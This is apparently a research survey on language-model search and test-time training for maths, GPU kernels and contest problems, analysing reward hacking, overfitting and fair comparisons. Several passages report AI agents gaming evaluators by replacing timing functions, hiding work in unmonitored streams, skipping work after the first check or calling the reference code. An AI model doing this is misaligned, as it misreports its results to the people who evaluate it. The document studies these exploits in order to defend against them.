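Narrowing a search to one kind of solution does little harm if that kind is the best, but it does more if the attempts converge on a flaw in the evaluator. Reward hacking means raising the evaluator's score without doing what its designers meant it to measure. The flaw can be a bug in the evaluator, a loophole in its rules, or a score that measures the wrong thing. Designers can fix a bug in the code and close a loophole with a stricter rule, but a score that measures the wrong thing will favour the wrong candidates even if the evaluator computes it correctly.

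### Bugs in the evaluator

The third autocorrelation inequality concerns the autoconvolution of a step function, which combines the function with a mirrored and shifted copy of itself. The function may take negative values, so its autoconvolution can too. If the pieces have heights h₁ … hₙ and the autoconvolution has values conv(k), the function proves the bound

2n · max |conv(k)| / (Σ hᵢ)²

The evaluator published with AlphaEvolve took the absolute value after finding the maximum, not before:

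| 2n · max conv(k) / (Σ hᵢ)² |

Consider a function with two pieces, of heights 3 and −2. Its autoconvolution has the values 9, −12 and 4, and its heights sum to 1. The correct formula uses the largest absolute value and gives 4 · 12 = 48, while the published one uses the largest value and gives 4 · 9 = 36. A search can therefore improve its score by making the autoconvolution values of largest magnitude negative.

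AlphaEvolve, whose model was frozen, reported a bound of 1.4557, but Wang and colleagues found that its step function scores substantially worse under the correct formula. The function behind the human bound of 1.4581, from 2010, also scores substantially worse, so the mismatch isn't limited to AI searches. Because ThetaEvolve used the corrected formula in both its trained and frozen runs, its best result, 1.4930, isn't comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

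A candidate can also tamper with the measurement, even when the evaluator measures the right thing. In tests for *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with hardware limits, some AI agents wrote code that replaced the timing functions. After such a change, the evaluator reports whatever runtime the replacement returns.

### A loophole that the rules permit

Computers round numbers, so evaluators for circle packing often tolerate tiny overlaps. OpenEvolve allows 10⁻⁶, ShinkaEvolve allows 10⁻⁷, and AlphaEvolve allows none. ThetaEvolve used OpenEvolve's rule, again with both trained and frozen models.

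If we take an exactly valid packing of 26 circles and enlarge every radius by half of 10⁻⁶, the packing still passes the evaluator's check, and the sum of the radii rises by 0.000013. This is enough to change the rankings, because the best results from ShinkaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and the later version of AlphaEvolve lie within about 0.000001 of one another.

Wang and colleagues corrected for the tolerance by subtracting 10⁻⁶ from every radius, which removes any permitted overlap and lowers the total by 0.000026. Their best score then falls from 2.6359857 to 2.6359597, which still beats the 2.6358628 from AlphaEvolve's first version. But the tolerance also complicates the comparison between training and frozen search. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the best trained run beat the best frozen run by only 0.0000023. The tolerance can add more than that, so the difference may come from greater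 use of the permitted overlap rather than a better packing.

### A score that measures the wrong thing

TTT-Discover trained its model on the runtime of TriMul kernels. The resulting kernels store intermediate values as 16-bit numbers, so the processor has less data to move. These numbers have only about three significant digits and can't exceed 65,504. The organisers of the GPUMode competition, who reviewed the work for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, considered the 16-bit storage fully consistent with the problem definition and its error tolerances, but warned that it could make full workloads numerically unstable. They noted that the best human entries used a similar overall strategy.

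The competition measured speed on fixed inputs, subject to an error limit. It didn't test whether a complete protein-structure model would remain stable with the kernel inside it. Rules also differ between evaluators, so a programming choice that is legitimate in one competition can be a violation in another. *SOL-ExecBench*, for example, counts it as reward hacking to do a 32-bit calculation in 16 bits and convert the result back.

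The biology problem raises a similar concern. TTT-Discover's trained model wrote a program for removing noise from single-cell data that includes steps that directly optimise the benchmark's metric. The program also did well on two datasets that the search never used, so its advantage was not specific to the training data. But Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the program, cautioned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights and recommended tests on biologically relevant tasks.

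### Why training raises the stakes

Given the same prompt, a frozen model is as likely to write an exploit in the last turn as in the first. The exploit can still spread when the archive places it in later prompts. Training can also spread it, because the update makes the model more likely to write the exploit even when the parent in the prompt doesn't contain it.

Suppose one attempt in a group of 64 finds an exploit and the other 63 get equal rewards. Under TTT-Discover's adaptive β, the exploit's exponential reward is about 28.8 times that of any other attempt. This gives it about 31% of the weight and an advantage of about +28, the same as any lone success in a group of this size. For each other attempt, the rest of the group averages (62 + 28.8)/63 ≈ 1.44 times its own exponential reward, so its advantage is 1/1.44 − 1 ≈ −0.31. The table compares this with two other rules, using m for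 the margin by which the exploit's reward exceeds the rest.

| Rule | Exploit | Each of the other 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive entropic | +28 | −0.31 |
| GRPO, divided by the standard deviation | +7.9 | −0.13 |
| Mean baseline only | +0.98m | −0.016m |

The first two rules reinforce an exploit that improves the score by a billionth as strongly as one that doubles it.

The same thing can happen early in training, when all the legitimate attempts fail. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write GPU kernels for many tasks. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, many outputs called the reference implementation they were supposed to replace. These were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and normalising the advantages reinforced them disproportionately. The remedies were a stronger starting model and a format check that gave zero reward to any kernel using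 the reference library's functions.

In TTT-Discover, the archive then spreads the exploit. The exploiting candidate ranks first, so the search is likely to expand it in the next turn and keep its two best children. Siblings can be parents in the same turn, so those two can produce four more, and those four can produce eight. If these descendants all outrank the candidates that don't use the exploit, they could take all eight parent slots by the fourth turn after its discovery.

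Deleting the exploit from the archive would no longer be enough, because the model could write it again. Restoring weights saved before the exploit appeared is safer, but it also discards whatever else the model has learned since. LoRA adapters are small enough to save after every turn, and *HarnessTTT* keeps a checkpoint from every round.

### How often it happens

Few studies have directly measured reward hacking during single-problem training. TTT-Discover, ThetaEvolve and HarnessTTT report best scores as their main results, rather than the number of attempts that exploited the evaluator. The argument that training makes exploits more dangerous therefore rests on the mechanism above and on evidence from other settings.

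*SpecBench* (2026) has the most relevant way of measuring the problem. Coding agents use a public score to improve programs over 100 steps, while a private score measures the real goal. An optimisation counts as hacking if the public score improves and the private one doesn't. The same test would work in a training run, provided the private score never affected the rewards or the choice of parents. On contest problems, however, this definition also counts programs that merely overfit the public test cases.

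Studies of training on many problems show that the reward can rise without a matching improvement in the answers. In the language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the reward from an imperfect checker rose while the share of correct answers fell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language models to grade medical and scientific answers. With a weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, while scores from a panel of stronger judges improved much less and then levelled off. With a stronger grader, the training reward stayed close to the panel's scores. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning. The survey describes this comparison, which covers one pair of models on one benchmark, as only suggestive.

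An exploit doesn't always become common during training. In one run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a model trained against a language-model judge produced one kind of exploiting answer five times in 76,800 attempts, and the exploit never became established. But that model trained on many problems in groups of eight, with no archive to preserve a rare success. At the same rate, a TTT-Discover run of 25,600 attempts would have about an 81% chance of producing the exploit at least once, and a single high-scoring example would be enough to put it in the archive.

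### Isolating the evaluator

The most basic defence is to stop candidates from reaching the scoring code. In ThetaEvolve, a candidate program writes its solution to a separate file, and an evaluator it can't modify reads that file. This takes little effort, but it wouldn't have prevented the error in the third autocorrelation inequality or the use of the circle-packing tolerance.

Isolation is harder for kernels because the candidate has to run while the evaluator measures it. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes kernels that moved work to parallel streams, which the timer didn't monitor. Waiting for all streams to finish before stopping the clock fixes this. The agents in *SOL-ExecBench* also exploited repeated measurements, for example by computing the correct result for the first check and then skipping the work. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of sham optimisation,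 including kernels that the program never calls and kernels whose output it ignores.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids many of these problems by installing the kernel in a real model-serving system. A client in a separate process sends requests and measures the time until the full response arrives, so work hidden from a kernel timer still counts. This makes the evaluation slower and the signal weaker. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the response time, cutting its running time by 10% shortens the response time by 0.5%, which could easily be smaller than the measurement noise.

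### HarnessTTT's critic

HarnessTTT needs extra protection because its trained proposer writes tools for the frozen executor, and a tool could exploit the evaluator in every later attempt. Its "critic" is a series of automatic checks on the tools, not a model that judges solutions.

Generated tools can read and edit the current program and request a score, but the interface hides the evaluator's code and the correct answers, and blocks network access. A static check allows only certain Python libraries. Each tool then has to pass a test in a sandbox, with limits of 20 seconds of processor time and 6 gigabytes of memory. If it fails, a model can make up to two attempts to repair it, and the system drops any tool that still fails. Harnesses that needed repairs receive a reward of −1, so the proposer gains nothing from tools that pass only after repair.

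The evidence that the critic works is weak. *HarnessTTT* doesn't compare runs with and without it, and the public release omits the sandbox, the checking code and the model's request logs. The paper says its safeguards are not an independently verified guarantee. It also quarantines two of its 14 tasks. On one of them, LLM-SQL, the system scored 0.9676, compared with 0.7985 for the best earlier system. When its harnesses were transferred to GPT-5.5, HarnessTTT matched or beat the best earlier results on nine tasks, or seven without the quarantined pair. The quarantine doesn't prove that either score came from an exploit, but these results need stronger evidence than a pass from the critic.

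### Ceilings, code reading and audits

A search program can set a limit on plausible scores and flag any score beyond it. Sometimes mathematics provides a firm limit. The constant in the Erdős problem is known to be greater than 0.379005, so a candidate that appeared to prove a smaller upper bound would reveal an error. But this check would miss an exploit that lowered the record only from 0.380876 to 0.3808.

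Results that exceed a ceiling on plausible scores should be inspected rather than automatically rejected. TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 4,531 microseconds for the best human kernel. A rule that rejected any kernel taking less than half the record time would have discarded it.

Reading the code can reveal an exploit whose score looks plausible. Reading only the winning program takes little time, but if it contains an exploit, the run may have used most of its budget reinforcing that exploit. Reading the best new candidate after each turn would mean reading 50 programs per TTT-Discover run. *SpecBench* also tests an automated version, in which a model criticises the candidates and its warnings are added to later prompts.

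A trusted but slow check can also correct the rewards before each update. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses audits to adjust the training direction. This reduced hacking and increased correctness in simple decision problems, and it reversed the decline in correctness in the language-model experiment. In TTT-Discover, one could audit the best attempt in each group and set its reward to zero if it failed. This would take 400 audits per run, or 1.6% of the attempts, plus more whenever the next-best attempt also needed checking. It would target the attempts that the entropic objective reinforces most strongly, but no published work has tested the method in a single-problem search.

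### Why a certificate is safer than a timing

A step function is a certificate that anyone can use to recompute the bound, without relying on the score calculated by the program that found it. That program has finished running, so it can't interfere with the check. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed TTT-Discover's results, explains that it is enough to check the constraints and evaluate the relevant quantity at a finite set of points. The overlap changes linearly between those points, so its maximum must occur at one of them. For the 600-piece Erdős function, the calculation involves about 600² = 360,000 products, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Using exact fractions would also rule out rounding errors.

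A measured runtime depends on the machine and the software, and the candidate's own code is running during the measurement. TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel took 1,161 microseconds on the official H100 leaderboard, but 1,291 (11% longer) when *HarnessTTT* measured it again. On another kernel problem, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested their candidates on three rented AMD processors of the same type and found that a different kernel was fastest on each. These differences make small exploits harder to detect, though they are not evidence of hacking. Repeating the measurement on an independent system helps but takes more hardware time. If the new system uses the same flawed timer, it will also produce the same error.

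Checking a certificate can also go wrong if the checker copies the original evaluator, so an independent check should start from the mathematical statement. The error in the third autocorrelation inequality could be fixed because the step functions still existed. Wang and colleagues could apply the correct formula to them without access to AlphaEvolve's model and without repeating its search.

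## When a solution fits only the cases it was scored on

Recomputing a candidate's score confirms that the score is correct, but not that the candidate will do as well on new inputs. Even with a sound evaluator, a search can fit a program so closely to the scored cases that the program loses its advantage on other inputs.

A solution overfits when it does better on the cases it was scored on than on others of the same kind. This matters whenever people want to use it on those other cases. The policy also overfits by specialising in one problem, but that does no harm if nobody reuses the weights.

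A construction that certifies a bound can't overfit in this way, because there are no other cases. TTT-Discover's step function proves that the Erdős constant is at most 0.380876, which is all it is needed for. The code that produced it may be useless on other problems, just as code that packs 26 circles well may fail with 27. But a contest program, a kernel or a statistical method has to work on inputs that the evaluator didn't test, so its score is only an estimate from a sample.

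*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compares searches with and without access to the evaluator's source code. On a signal-processing task, the code included the fixed test cases. Access to it could inflate the score on those cases while reducing performance on new kinds of signal and noise. On circle packing, where the evaluator scores the one arrangement that matters, access changed the score by less than 1%.

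### Denoising other datasets

Single-cell sequencing counts RNA molecules from each gene in each cell but misses many of them. Nobody knows the true counts, so the denoising benchmark randomly divides the observed molecules into two parts. The program denoises one part, and the evaluator compares the result with the other. TTT-Discover's rewards came only from a dataset of pancreas cells. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then tested the final program on datasets of blood cells (PBMC) and lung cells (Tabula).

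| Method | PBMC score | Tabula score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, the starting program | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Independent attempts | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The improvement held on both datasets, so it wasn't specific to pancreas cells. The score averages two measures, squared error and a statistical test of fit to count data. Squared error, which TTT-Discover used as its reward, fell from 0.19 to 0.15 on PBMC and from 0.18 to 0.14 on Tabula. The other measure didn't change at the published precision.

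Testing a program on new datasets can't show whether it has fitted the metric itself, because the benchmark scores every dataset in the same way. Eric Sun's doubt about the biological value of the improvement therefore remains unresolved.

The results were less reassuring with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Feng and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with it three times and selected the program from each run using only its error on the training data. The average squared error was 0.209 on PBMC and 0.196 on Tabula, slightly worse than the published figures for MAGIC. Either overfitting or one bad run among the three could explain this.

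### Contest programs on official tests

For the two AtCoder contests, Yuksekgonul and colleagues generated local test cases with the organisers' public generator, then submitted their best program for each contest to be scored on the official private cases. Their program for the fishing-net contest, ahc039, scored 567,062, and the best human scored 566,997. Their program for the production-planning contest, ahc058, scored 848,414,228, ahead of ALE-Agent at 848,373,282 and the best human at 847,674,723.

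These official scores are good evidence that the programs work on new cases from the same generator. The first-place rankings are less secure, because the lead over the runner-up was 0.01% in one contest and 0.005% in the other. A different set of private cases might have put the runner-up first in either contest.

A program can improve on the tests used during a search and still do worse on tests held back from it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored programs from frozen-model searches on ten AtCoder problems, using the private tests. In nine of 30 combinations of search system and problem, the public score rose during the search but the private result fell. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. On ahc039, ShinkaEvolve's program lost 32 points. Each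 search ran for only 100 iterations, so overfitting doesn't require a long run or training the model during the search.

Guidance-TTT trains a small model to guide a larger one. On ahc058, its best local score was 0.46% higher with the 14-billion-parameter guide than with the 8-billion-parameter guide. *Evolving in Thought Space* also gives the official scores, which were 850,082,731 with the larger guide and 849,063,233 with the smaller one. That difference is 0.12%, about a quarter of the local difference.

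In other searches, solutions have kept their lead on new cases. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a frozen-model system whose bin-packing programs beat the alternatives on every unseen set of instances. On one standard set, they used 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's heuristic and 5.8% for a classic rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it.

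### Kernels on other hardware and software

TTT-Discover trained on TriMul runtimes from H100 processors only. Its best kernel also beat the best human entries on three other processors, each with its own leaderboard.

| Processor | Best human | TTT-Discover | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,531.5 | 2,198.2 | 51% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,038.9 | 914.2 | 12% |
| AMD MI300X | 2,515.8 | 1,555.7 | 38% |

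The kernel's design probably helps to explain this. It merges many small operations so that the processor moves less data, and it leaves the large matrix multiplication to the manufacturer's library, which suits each chip. These savings don't depend on details of the H100. However, the tests on other hardware still used the competition's inputs, so they provide little evidence about matrices of other sizes.

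The other kernel problem was MLA-Decode, part of the software that runs DeepSeek's language models. The competition used MI300X processors, but too few were available, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on runtimes from NVIDIA's H200. After training, they used an MI300X to choose among the finished kernels, then compared the results on three rented MI300X processors. The table gives average times in microseconds, with 95% confidence intervals.

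| MI300X processor | Best human | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,653.8 (1,637.3–1,670.3) | 1,669.1 (1,649.2–1,688.9) |
| 2 | 1,688.6 (1,672.8–1,704.3) | 1,706.1 (1,685.9–1,726.3) |
| 3 | 1,668.7 (1,637.0–1,700.3) | 1,671.3 (1,646.0–1,696.5) |

TTT-Discover's kernels were slightly slower on average on all three processors and never significantly faster, even though the comparison used its best kernel for each one. Training on the wrong hardware may have kept it from setting the record, but the human entries may also have been harder to beat on this problem.

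Software can matter as much as hardware. *Evolving in Thought Space* tests finished TriMul kernels on an H100 with three versions of Triton, the language they are written in. Guidance-TTT selected its kernel on version 3.3.1. K-Search is another automated system. Times are again in microseconds.

| Kernel | Triton 3.3.1 | Triton 3.4.0 | Triton 3.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance-TTT, 14B guide | 1,129 | 1,124 | 1,072 |
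| K-Search | 1,131 | 1,169 | 1,154 |
| TTT-Discover | 1,262 | 1,229 | 1,164 |
| Top public leaderboard entry | 1,128 | 1,112 | 1,062 |

TTT-Discover's kernel had taken 1,161 microseconds on the official leaderboard. It was 9% slower than that on version 3.3.1 and almost exactly as fast on 3.6.0, so a fair comparison times both kernels in the same environment. Guidance-TTT's lead over K-Search grew from 2 microseconds on the version used for selection to 82 on the newest version. Overfitting to the old version would have made the lead shrink.

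### Lasso solvers on unseen data

The lasso is a statistical method that fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. Guidance-TTT searched for fast C++ programs that compute the fit for a range of penalties. A valid solver had to match a reference program's value of the quantity being minimised to within one part in a million. Its score was the inverse of its average solving time on 17 cases.

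After the search, the finished solvers were tested without further changes on 15 unseen cases. Four were real datasets, and 11 were artificial stress tests with up to 50,000 variables. SimpleTES is an earlier automated search system.

| Solver | Real datasets passed | Stress tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleTES | 4 of 4 | 9 of 11 |
| Guidance-TTT, 8B guide, GLM-5.2 writes the code | 4 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
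| Guidance-TTT, 14B guide, GLM-5.2 writes the code | 4 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Guidance-TTT, 8B guide, gpt-oss-120b writes the code | 2 of 4 | 11 of 11 |

The last solver passed every artificial test and failed on half of the real data, so stress tests alone would have missed its weakness.

The solvers' speed advantage was less consistent than their correctness. On the 17 search cases, the solver from the 8-billion-parameter guide was 1.40 times as fast as SimpleTES. On the four real datasets it was slower, taking 4.0 milliseconds against 3.4. A separate test used 11 real datasets, including two of those four. The 8-billion-parameter guide's solver was faster on all nine datasets where both programs were accurate enough, averaging 1.28 times the speed of SimpleTES. The solver from the 14-billion-parameter guide was only 1.05 times as fast as SimpleTES on average, because it took 64 seconds on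 one large dataset and SimpleTES took 10.

### Why the best score is usually too good

Even if no program is tailored to the scored cases, the winning score tends to overstate the winner's quality. Suppose a search produces many kernels that all really take 2,000 microseconds, and each timing has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 microseconds. The timings are right on average, but the fastest one probably had a lucky error. On average, the fastest of N timings is 20·κ microseconds too low, where κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

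| Number of timings | 1 | 16 | 512 | 25,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0 | 1.77 | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Expected fastest time | 2,000 | 1,965 | 1,939 | 1,918 |

After 25,600 attempts, the search would seem to have found a 4% improvement that doesn't exist.

Real kernels do differ in speed. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the true runtimes have standard deviation s and the timing errors have standard deviation e, the measured runtimes have standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²). Only a fraction h² = s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's measured lead over the average is real, so

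overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

With s and e both 20, the kernel that measures fastest out of 25,600 appears to be 115 microseconds faster than average but is really 58 faster. If e is 2 instead, the overstatement is less than 1 microsecond. The bias grows as the errors get larger relative to the real differences, so it can get worse late in a run, when the leading kernels are almost equally fast. For a bound computed exactly from a step function, e is zero and there is no bias.

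The choice of cases also adds error. A contest program's average score on 150 generated cases would be different on another 150, and rerunning it on the same cases can't remove this difference. In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small, fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

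Guidance-TTT's results suggest a similar effect. During the search, the best lasso solver from the 14-billion-parameter guide scored 0.235, and the best from the 8-billion-parameter guide scored 0.213. On newly generated inputs, the same two solvers averaged 0.173 and 0.174, respectively, over five runs. The second evaluation used a different environment, which may account for much of the drop, but the larger guide's 10% lead also disappeared.

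### Splitting the cases before the run

Keeping some cases out of the search guards against both overfitting and selection bias. A search on a problem with many possible inputs could proceed as follows.

1. Before the run, divide the cases into a search set, a selection set and a report set. Keep the last two out of the prompts, the rewards and the archive.
2. Train the model and choose parents using only the search set.
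3. After the run, freeze a shortlist of perhaps 20 candidates. Measure each again on the selection set, several times if the scores are noisy, and choose one.
4. Measure that candidate once on the report set, alongside the program it is meant to beat, and publish the result even if it is disappointing.

In the timing example, timing each finalist 100 more times would reduce the error in its average to 2 microseconds, provided the errors are independent. The best of 20 equally fast kernels would then appear only about 4 microseconds too fast, and timing that kernel again on the report set would remove this bias. Measuring the finalists takes 2,000 timings, which is few compared with the 25,600 attempts in a run.

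*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar split for agents that compete in machine-learning contests. The agents could train their models on 80% of the labelled data. Another 10% guided the search, the last 10% was used only to choose the final entry, and a separate test set measured the result. The average entry beat 71.8% of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. When the agents instead reported their own scores on splits that could change, the average entry beat 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72 hours.

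Choosing the final entry on the search data gave nearly the same result as choosing it on the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent, noisy evaluation caused most of the decline that researchers had earlier blamed on overfitting. They warn that true overfitting may still appear with more computation. A run with 25,600 attempts is a harder test than their contests, where each candidate could take hours to train and evaluate, which limits how many a search can try.

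The cases should also be varied. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends broad test sets that include unusual inputs, so that a search can't succeed by hard-coding behaviour for a narrow workload. Results on a new processor or a new kind of dataset are worth reporting separately from results on more cases of the same kind, because the two measure different things.

If there are too few cases for three fixed sets, researchers can reuse some of them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze the shortlist and repeatedly split a pool of cases that the search never used. In each split, they use one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure the weighted result. The average over many splits estimates how well the selection rule works, not how good any one program is.

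A report set loses its value if people use it to choose between candidates. SimpleTES's official ahc058 score of 849,325,750 is the highest of ten submissions, so it has some of the same upward bias as the fastest of ten timings. A small report set also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six percentage points.

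## Does training beat searching with fixed weights?

Two runs of the same search method can end with different results by chance, so comparing one run with training to one run with fixed weights may reveal little about the effect of training. Many published comparisons also change something besides training, such as the archive or the time limit.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test changes only the training. Both searches start with the same model and use the same prompts, evaluator, time limits and rule for choosing parents. If that rule differed, the trained search might do better only because it picked better parents.

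The budget is harder to match. Most studies give both searches the same number of attempts, which favours training, because training on an attempt takes extra computation. Feng and colleagues warn that equal numbers of attempts do not imply equal numbers of tokens, running time or cost. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, and training on it takes roughly another four to six. A search with fixed weights could therefore make three to four times as many attempts with the same computation. At Tinker's July 2026 prices, it could make only 2 to 2.4 times as many attempts for the cost of a standard TTT-Discover run.

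Both methods also need several runs. If training had no effect, the trained search would still win half of all single-run comparisons. All the trained runs would beat all the frozen ones 1 time in 20 with three runs each, and 1 time in 252 with five runs each. Gupta and colleagues ran their baseline 30 to 100 times for each combination of model and problem, so they could estimate how often the best of five baseline runs would equal a new method's best of five. Thirty frozen runs at TTT-Discover's scale would cost about $5,400 in sampling at the lower of the July prices. None of the following tests of training had that many runs.

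### TTT-Discover against two frozen searches

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with independent attempts and with OpenEvolve. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b and 25,600 attempts. AlphaEvolve, whose results they were trying to beat, used Google's Gemini 2.0 models.

| Method | Erdős bound (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) |
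|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set records on the first two problems but not on the third. It improved on AlphaEvolve's Erdős bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the best human bound. Independent attempts with no archive or training also beat AlphaEvolve on this problem, by three-eighths as much as TTT-Discover did. A good part of the gain must therefore come from the model and the number of attempts.

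OpenEvolve is a weaker baseline than it appears, because its prompts grow so long that many attempts reached Tinker's token limit before the model had finished. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out this problem, but they left the prompts unchanged to stay faithful to OpenEvolve. A search with fixed weights and shorter prompts might have done much better.

On the first autocorrelation inequality, the run started with gradient-based methods, which lowered the bound to about 1.510, and then used linear programming, which lowered it to about 1.504. The last gains came from concentrating on the constraints closest to their limits. Nobody suggested these steps during the run, but an archive can also pass ideas from one turn to the next, so the sequence isn't evidence that the weights had learned them.

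The gap was larger on the TriMul kernel. TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds on the official H100 leaderboard. The best of 25,600 independent attempts took 5,390 microseconds, slower than the fifth-best human entry at 4,233. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because independent attempts have no archive and OpenEvolve chooses parents differently from TTT-Discover.

### Separating the archive from the training

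For TriMul, Yuksekgonul and colleagues did isolate the effect of training by varying it separately from the choice of parents, with 25,600 attempts per run. The table gives the runtime of each run's best kernel in microseconds, measured with their own evaluator rather than the leaderboard's. "ε-greedy" means expanding the best candidate 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A dash marks a combination they didn't test.

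| Training | No reuse of candidates | ε-greedy | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | – | 2,061 |
| Average reward | 5,329 | – | 1,986 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | – | – | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | 5,274 | 1,329 | 1,203 |

Reusing candidates from an archive, without training, made the best kernel 2.6 times as fast. Adding TTT-Discover's training made it another 1.7 times as fast, but the same training without reuse made it only 1.5% faster. Reuse therefore contributed more than training did.

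Each number comes from a single run. Luck is unlikely to explain the effect of the archive, since all three runs without it ended above 5,200 microseconds and all five runs with it ended at 2,061 or below. The effect of training is less certain. A search that finds one key idea early can build on it for the rest of the run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that an early lucky kernel helped ε-greedy. With only one run of frozen PUCT, we can't tell how often it would reach 1,500 microseconds instead of 2,061. The difference between 1,203 and 1,329 is even weaker evidence about which way of choosing parents is better.

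The order of the four PUCT results fits the theory. The more strongly the training favoured the best attempts, the faster the kernel. If the training made no difference, this order would occur by chance 1 time in 24. But the frozen run was also the cheapest, and for the price of the trained run, one could have made two frozen runs and kept the better kernel.

The benefit of training may also depend on the model that writes the code. In Guidance-TTT, the much stronger GLM-5.2 wrote the kernels, and training the guide lowered the runtime only from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds.

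### Repeated runs with and without training

ThetaEvolve allows a cleaner test because its training step is optional. Wang and colleagues ran each version three times, and the table gives the average result, with the best in brackets. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trained runs had 200 turns on the first two problems and 100 on the determinant problem, while the longer frozen runs had 600 and 300. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the trained runs had 65 turns and the longer frozen runs had 100.

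| Model and problem | Trained | Frozen, same number of turns | Frozen, longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, circle packing (higher is better) | 2.3498 (2.5225) | 2.0265 (2.1343) | 2.0991 (2.2491) |
| 1.5B, third autocorrelation (lower) | 1.6412 (1.6053) | 1.6831 (1.6155) | 1.6766 (1.6123) |
| 1.5B, matrix determinant (higher) | 0.4808 (0.5635) | 0.3264 (0.4961) | 0.4920 (0.5375) |
| 8B, circle packing (higher) | 2.6359840 (2.6359857) | 2.6354195 (2.6359831) | 2.6359541 (2.6359834) |
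| 8B, third autocorrelation (lower) | 1.5210 (1.4930) | 1.5498 (1.5084) | 1.5491 (1.5084) |
| 8B, matrix determinant (higher) | 0.5696 (0.5764) | 0.5500 (0.5733) | 0.5515 (0.5733) |
| 8B, second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9444 (0.9469) | 0.9411 (0.9433) | 0.9418 (0.9434) |

With the same number of turns, training improved both the average and the best result in all seven rows. If training had no effect, the best trained run would win all seven by chance about 1 time in 128. That figure slightly overstates the evidence for training, because the small model's win on the third autocorrelation inequality depended on which of two reward settings Wang and colleagues used. The chance of winning at least six of the seven is 1 in 16.

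Running the frozen search for longer was a poor substitute for training. With the larger model, 35 more turns improved neither the best bound on the third inequality nor the best determinant. Starting several frozen runs looks more promising. In four of the seven rows, the best of three frozen runs with the same number of turns beat the average trained run. Three frozen runs may take about as much compute as one trained run, so it is unclear which is the better use of compute. Someone who can use only one kind of run and wants the best result from many repetitions would still choose training, because the best trained run won every time.

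### Whether the weights really learn to search

During a trained run, the archive and the weights improve together. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues took the weights from turn 150 of their best circle-packing run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and started a new search with them, without further training. The new search improved faster than the trained runs had, and ended well above searches with the original weights, though slightly below the best trained run. Only the weights carried over, so the model must have learned something that helps it search.

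Training on one problem also helped the model on others. On two tasks it had not trained on, the circle-packing weights raised the average result considerably and the best result slightly. Their results often matched or beat those of runs trained on those tasks. This is surprising for a method whose weights are meant to be discarded, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training on one or several open problems could become part of how developers prepare a general model.

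Training on formatting alone failed on the third autocorrelation inequality, so learning to follow the output format can't by itself explain the result there. But the formatting reward also went to programs that crashed, so the experiment can't rule out that the model mostly learns to write programs that run. A control that gave every valid solution the same reward would test this.

The evidence for learned search skills also comes from one small model and one set of weights, which Wang and colleagues chose from the best run. A small model has more basic mistakes to unlearn, so a larger one might gain less from training.

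### Written notes instead of training

A search can also store its experience as text. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, from October 2026, tests this with a method called TTME, which keeps the weights fixed. The model that writes the candidates also writes two kinds of notes.

- **Guidelines** are one-line lessons about making programs work. One warned that a random-number function does not accept a certain argument and gave the replacement. The model proposes up to three at a time, and the system keeps at most 24 and drops any that no recent result has confirmed for 20 turns.
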